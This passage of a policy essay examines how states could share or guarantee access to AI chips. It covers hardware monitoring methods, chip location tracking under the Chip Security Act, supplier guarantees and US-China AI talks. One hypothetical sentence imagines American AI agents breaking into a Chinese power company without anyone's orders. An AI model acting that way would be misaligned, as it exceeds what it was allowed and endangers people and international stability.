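| Scheme | Who supplies | Who receives, and on what terms | Who decides | Cost of leaving | Likely effect on conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace (proposal) | United States and allies | Members that regulate frontier AI and help to keep it from outsiders | Members, through a standards body | Future chips and models | Lower if China can join, perhaps higher if it can't |
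| Secure Chips Agreement (proposal) | The few countries that make advanced chips | Countries that an international agency finds compliant | The agency and the exporters | Future chips | Gives China a way out of the controls if it trusts the offer |
| US-led allied project (proposal) | United States, allies and companies | Partners, according to their contribution | Mostly Washington | Access to joint models | Less fear of surprise attack, but China stays outside |
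| Middle-power partnership (proposal) | Members, using American chips | Members, according to their contribution | Member governments and appointed managers | Licences and cheap access | Less exposure to coercion, but one more competitor |
| EU programme (operating) | The EU and participating countries | Researchers and companies that apply | The Commission and participating countries | Time on shared machines | Small |
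| Pax Silica and AI Exports Program (operating) | Mostly American companies | Partners and paying customers | Washington | Goodwill and faster licences | Steadier supply among partners, sharper division from China |
| Gulf agreements (operating) | Nvidia and other American companies | Approved companies, under US security and political terms | Washington | New chips, support and software | Closer ties with Washington, but targets near a war |
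| China's offers (partly operating) | Chinese government and companies | Any willing country, mostly models and training | Beijing, perhaps with a new organisation | Little for open models, more for hardware | Depends on whether American partners may accept |
| UN fund (proposal) | Voluntary donors | Poorer countries | The UN and donors | Future grants | Small |
| Draft halt to superintelligence (proposal) | Nobody; owners put chips under monitoring | Members may run existing models | A coalition led by the United States and China | Sanctions, possibly force | Removes the race if it holds, risks war if a country refuses |

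The schemes that deliver the most chips require loyalty, payment and protection against smuggling. They don't require limits on the models that recipients train, as O'Keefe or Belfield would. Washington could add such a condition to future licences fairly easily, because the Gulf states already accept intrusive terms. The condition would be harder to defend if American companies faced weaker rules at home.

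Partner groups also make it more likely that the world will divide into rival blocs. If India and the UAE get chips partly because they help keep chips from China, each new member gives Beijing another reason to expect its own access to get worse. In Copeland's theory, that expectation is a cause of war. The members' case is that a dependable supply among themselves removes quarrels that scarcity would otherwise cause, and that China would face American controls even without Pax Silica. Both arguments can be true, so the group's effect depends a good deal on whether it offers China any terms, and at present it offers none. Licences for H200s give China some chips, but Washington can end the licences whenever it likes, so they are a poor substitute for the guaranteed share that would make a declining state willing to wait.

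## Making a promise of access believable

A guaranteed share of compute reassures a state only if the state believes the guarantee. A country that depends on imported chips or rented computing time has reason to fear being cut off later, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June 2026. The supplier fears that the recipient will pass the chips to others or use them against the supplier.

Measures that ease a supplier's fear of smuggling can increase a buyer's fear of being cut off. Suppose Nvidia sold Indonesia chips with an off-switch that Washington controlled. American officials would worry less about smuggling, because they could disable any chips that turned up in Shenzhen. But Indonesia would have spent billions on data centres that a foreign government could shut down during a dispute about tariffs. Without the switch, Indonesia would be safer, but Washington would have little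 more than Indonesia's word that the chips would stay there. A believable promise therefore needs a way for the supplier to check on the chips, and a reason for it to keep supplying a recipient that passes the checks.

### What a supplier can check

A supplier would want to know where the chips are, how many there are and roughly what they are computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 methods of monitoring or controlling chips and grades how close each is to use. "Currently deployable" methods have a working system or prototype, "near-term" ones need engineering but no new science, those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

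| Purpose | Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Timing a chip's replies to known servers | Near-term | Shows where a chip is, but not who uses it |
| Count chips | Inspecting data centres | Currently deployable | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Count chips | Measuring a site's power use | Currently deployable for rough estimates | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
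| Count chips | A register that follows each chip from factory to disposal | Near-term | Needs chip identities that nobody can forge |
| See what they do | Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Currently deployable | Misses computers outside the cloud |
| See what they do | Tamper-resistant counters inside the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
| Stop misuse | Closing a cloud customer's account | Currently deployable | The customer can go elsewhere |
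| Stop misuse | An off-switch inside the chip | Requires R&D | Many states would reject foreign control |

Checks work much better when the operator cooperates. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and processor activity has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against an operator trying to disguise a training run. Inspectors can already visit a data centre and count the chips, but short-notice inspections that could catch active deception are not yet feasible.

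Rivals would need the methods that are furthest from ready. Leading chip firms would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop built-in counters, and it would take another four years before enough of the world's chips had them. A programme that began now would finish between 2032 and 2034. By then chip production may be less concentrated, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to take part.

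The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, reports that experts disagree widely about how hard it would be to build hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic think it could be produced at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it can't be done at all. Given this disagreement, a government would be unwise to sign a deal that depended on such hardware arriving on time.

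The brief also describes equipment that operators could add to existing chips, such as tamper-detecting meters for power and for the data passing between chips. These meters can't show what a chip is calculating, but constant traffic between chips would suggest a training run. That clue may become less reliable, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

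Ansari argues that governance hardware should make tampering evident but need not prevent it. International nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard, since a country that breaks a seal on stored material will have to explain why. This standard seems right for a deal whose main penalty is the loss of future chips, but it would be too weak for one in which a single undetected month of training could decide the outcome.

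### Location tracking and the Chip Security Act

Location checks are the closest to becoming law. In the usual design, a server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the number, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

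A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's key and use it to reply from a computer near Singapore, or find a similar trick. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The H100 already has hardware that could support the method. But an unplugged chip sends no reply, so an inspector would still have to find out whether it was in a warehouse or in China.

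Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. It does not prescribe a tracking method, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

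The Act is not yet law. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that by November the Senate had put it in its version of the annual defence bill, but the administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that negotiators needed to put it in the final text. Congress still has to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

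Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, with its chief executive due before Congress that week, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits. This weakens the claim that tracking may be infeasible, although customers who agree to run the software are easier to track than smugglers. Nvidia's objection to off-switches is stronger. It argued in 2025 that hackers could also use a built-in way to disable chips.

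China objected before the Act had passed either chamber. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, then the main chip Nvidia could sell there, had hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which Nvidia denied. The Act as described requires chips to report their location, not to shut down. But some researchers have proposed chips that stop working when nobody can confirm where they are. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the Act would also have the Commerce Department study further safeguards, so a buyer could reasonably wonder what a later version of the Act would require.

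Importing states worry about tracking because a complete list of chip locations would show Washington how much compute a country like Malaysia has and where to find it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that such basic facts can reveal strategic secrets. Sharing the list with the host government, or having a neutral body keep it, would partly address this concern. Tracking could also help honest importers, because a Malaysian company could prove that its chips had stayed in Malaysia, though not that it wasn't renting them to a Chinese developer.

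Whistleblowers can report violations that technical monitoring misses. The US Senate has passed a bill that would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from chip smugglers they expose, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Rewards need no new hardware, and a warehouse clerk may know more about a diverted shipment than any server records. They work less well inside an authoritarian state, where a clerk who talked to American officials could go to prison.

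### What could bind the supplier

Nearly all of this technology monitors or restricts the recipient. To bind the supplier, a deal has to make the supplier lose something by cutting off access, or make a cut-off less useful by leaving the recipient with a fallback. The table ranks five arrangements by how much the supplier would lose if it stopped supplying, from most to least.

| Arrangement | What a cut-off would cost the supplier | What the recipient would still have |
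|---|---|---|
| Mutual dependence | Goods it needs, possibly within weeks | Its own means of retaliation |
| Shared ownership | Investments within the recipient's reach | Assets on its own territory |
| Treaty guarantee | Trust among other partners, perhaps compensation | A legal claim |
| Stockpile held by a third party | Lost sales and some diplomatic embarrassment | A limited emergency supply |
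| Chips on the recipient's soil | Lost sales, which a shortage lets it replace | All the chips already delivered |

Mutual dependence comes first because the recipient can punish a cut-off without help from a court or an ally. China's magnets gave it this leverage in 2025, but few other countries have anything comparable. Mutual dependence is also an uncomfortable basis for peace because it relies on a constant threat of retaliation.

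How well shared ownership protects access depends heavily on where the assets are. In the 1970s Iran lent $1 billion to help build a uranium-enrichment plant in France, in return for the right to a tenth of its output. The two countries fell out after Iran's 1979 revolution, and Iran never received any of the uranium, though France eventually repaid the loan. Qatar will be in a better position, because American companies will own data centres on its territory with up to 200,000 chips. If Washington cut Qatar off, Qatar could seize the data centres. The companies know this, so they would have a strong reason to lobby against a cut-off.

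A treaty makes a promise politically harder to break, but domestic law can still override it. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur nuclear plant for thirty years. After India's 1974 test, Congress barred nuclear exports to countries that did not accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, and American deliveries stopped. France took over supply in the 1980s. When India negotiated a new nuclear agreement with the United States in the 2000s, it obtained American support for building its own fuel reserve. A treaty on chips would have the same weakness, because American courts apply a later act of Congress over an earlier treaty.

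The best-known stockpile held by a third party is the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank in Kazakhstan. It took its first delivery in 2019 and holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. A member can buy some if its normal supply fails for reasons outside ordinary commerce, provided it has a full inspection agreement and inspectors have found no diversion. The agency owns the fuel, so the original supplier has no vote on the sale. A country that keeps its inspection promises can therefore expect fuel even after a quarrel with Russia or the United States, and has less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make bomb material. No member is known to have drawn on the bank, which may mean it works as a deterrent or the market has been reliable enough without it.

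A bank of chips would be harder to run than a uranium bank, because uranium keeps for decades while a chip loses much of its competitive value within a few years. Storing chips during a shortage would also be wasteful. At the spring's rental price of about $5 an hour, a bank that left 100,000 B200s idle would forgo about $4.4 billion a year in rent. The bank would do better to run the chips and rent them to customers who agreed to give them up in an emergency. Washington would also have to license the emergency users in advance, because otherwise the bank would depend on the government it was meant to insure against.

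Chips on the recipient's soil are last in the table because a supplier loses little by halting new deliveries when other buyers are waiting. But installed chips keep working, and if they have no off-switch, the supplier could stop them only by sabotage or attack. For most countries, having chips on their own soil is the most practical protection. A small state could combine it with a treaty and a claim on a running reserve, but it would still slowly fall behind after a cut-off.

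Governments could also share control of an off-switch. In one design Ansari describes, chips would run only while they held a current licence, which all or most of a group of governments would have to approve. Suppose the United States, Indonesia and a neutral body each held a key, and any two could renew the licence. Washington could not then shut down Indonesia's data centres on its own, and Indonesia could not keep misusing them without another keyholder's approval. The neutral body would have to act promptly, though, because the licence would lapse if it did not respond and Washington refused to renew. No prototype exists, and Ansari rates this kind of shared control as speculative.

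### The US–China dialogue on AI

The United States and China have begun talking about AI, but the talks so far would not guarantee anyone access to compute. The two countries held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical.

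If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company without anyone's orders, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack, and a quick call over the channel could prevent a conflict. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will answer the call on each side. Beijing would also have to believe the explanation, since a government that had ordered an attack would say it was an accident too.

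According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to use their next exchange to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping people in control of them. He did not mention access to chips as a topic.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new BIS rule. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that AI chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's account of the meeting. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that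 neither government has said how anyone would monitor it.

Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the exchange due by November was set for the 27th. It is unclear whether officials met that day and, if so, whether they discussed chips. Trump and Xi expect to see each other again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### Could rivals trade access for restraint?

The United States could offer China a steady supply of good chips if China accepted inspections, kept the chips away from its armed forces and limited its largest training runs. Both could gain from this. If the chips came in instalments, the two sides would not have to trust each other completely, because each would risk only one instalment at a time.

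A deal on access holds if its future is worth more to each side than what that side could gain by cheating now. Suppose each year of the deal is worth 1 to each side, and both think there is an 80 per cent chance each year that it will continue. Its future is then worth 4 (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on). If the chance is 50 per cent, its future is worth 1. A government that could gain 2 by cheating would therefore keep the deal at 80 per cent but break it at 50 per cent.

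The relationship between the United States and China looks more like the second case. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump is due to leave office in January 2029, and the two governments have extended their trade truce only until 10 January 2027. Congress is close to passing the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and make it harder for later administrations to loosen controls. If it becomes law, a president who wanted to promise China those chips might be unable to deliver them.

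China may not want access on these terms. Bessent says Chinese orders for H200s have been few because China is trying to build its own chips, and Nvidia says it has stopped selling the H200s that Washington licensed. Bessent has an interest in making the controls look harmless, but a lack of demand doesn't easily explain the shortage of orders, since Chinese companies were hurrying to rent capacity abroad at the same time. Beijing seems to prefer less capable chips of its own to better ones that Washington can take away. Trump has suggested selling Blackwells in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced chips, but that would not change this preference much.

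The checks are also weakest between the United States and China, where the stakes are highest. Inspectors could count the chips in declared Chinese data centres, but they couldn't yet prove that a training run had stayed under a limit. China would presumably demand similar restraint from American developers, but Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and on present evidence he is probably right.

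A smaller trade looks more feasible. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes neutral data centres that rival parties would build and guard together. The United States and China could put a few thousand older chips in one and open it to medical or climate researchers from both countries. Cheating would gain either side very little, so the deal could hold even if its future were in doubt. The two countries would still compete to build the most advanced AI, but their inspectors could practise counting chips and checking workloads while the stakes were low.
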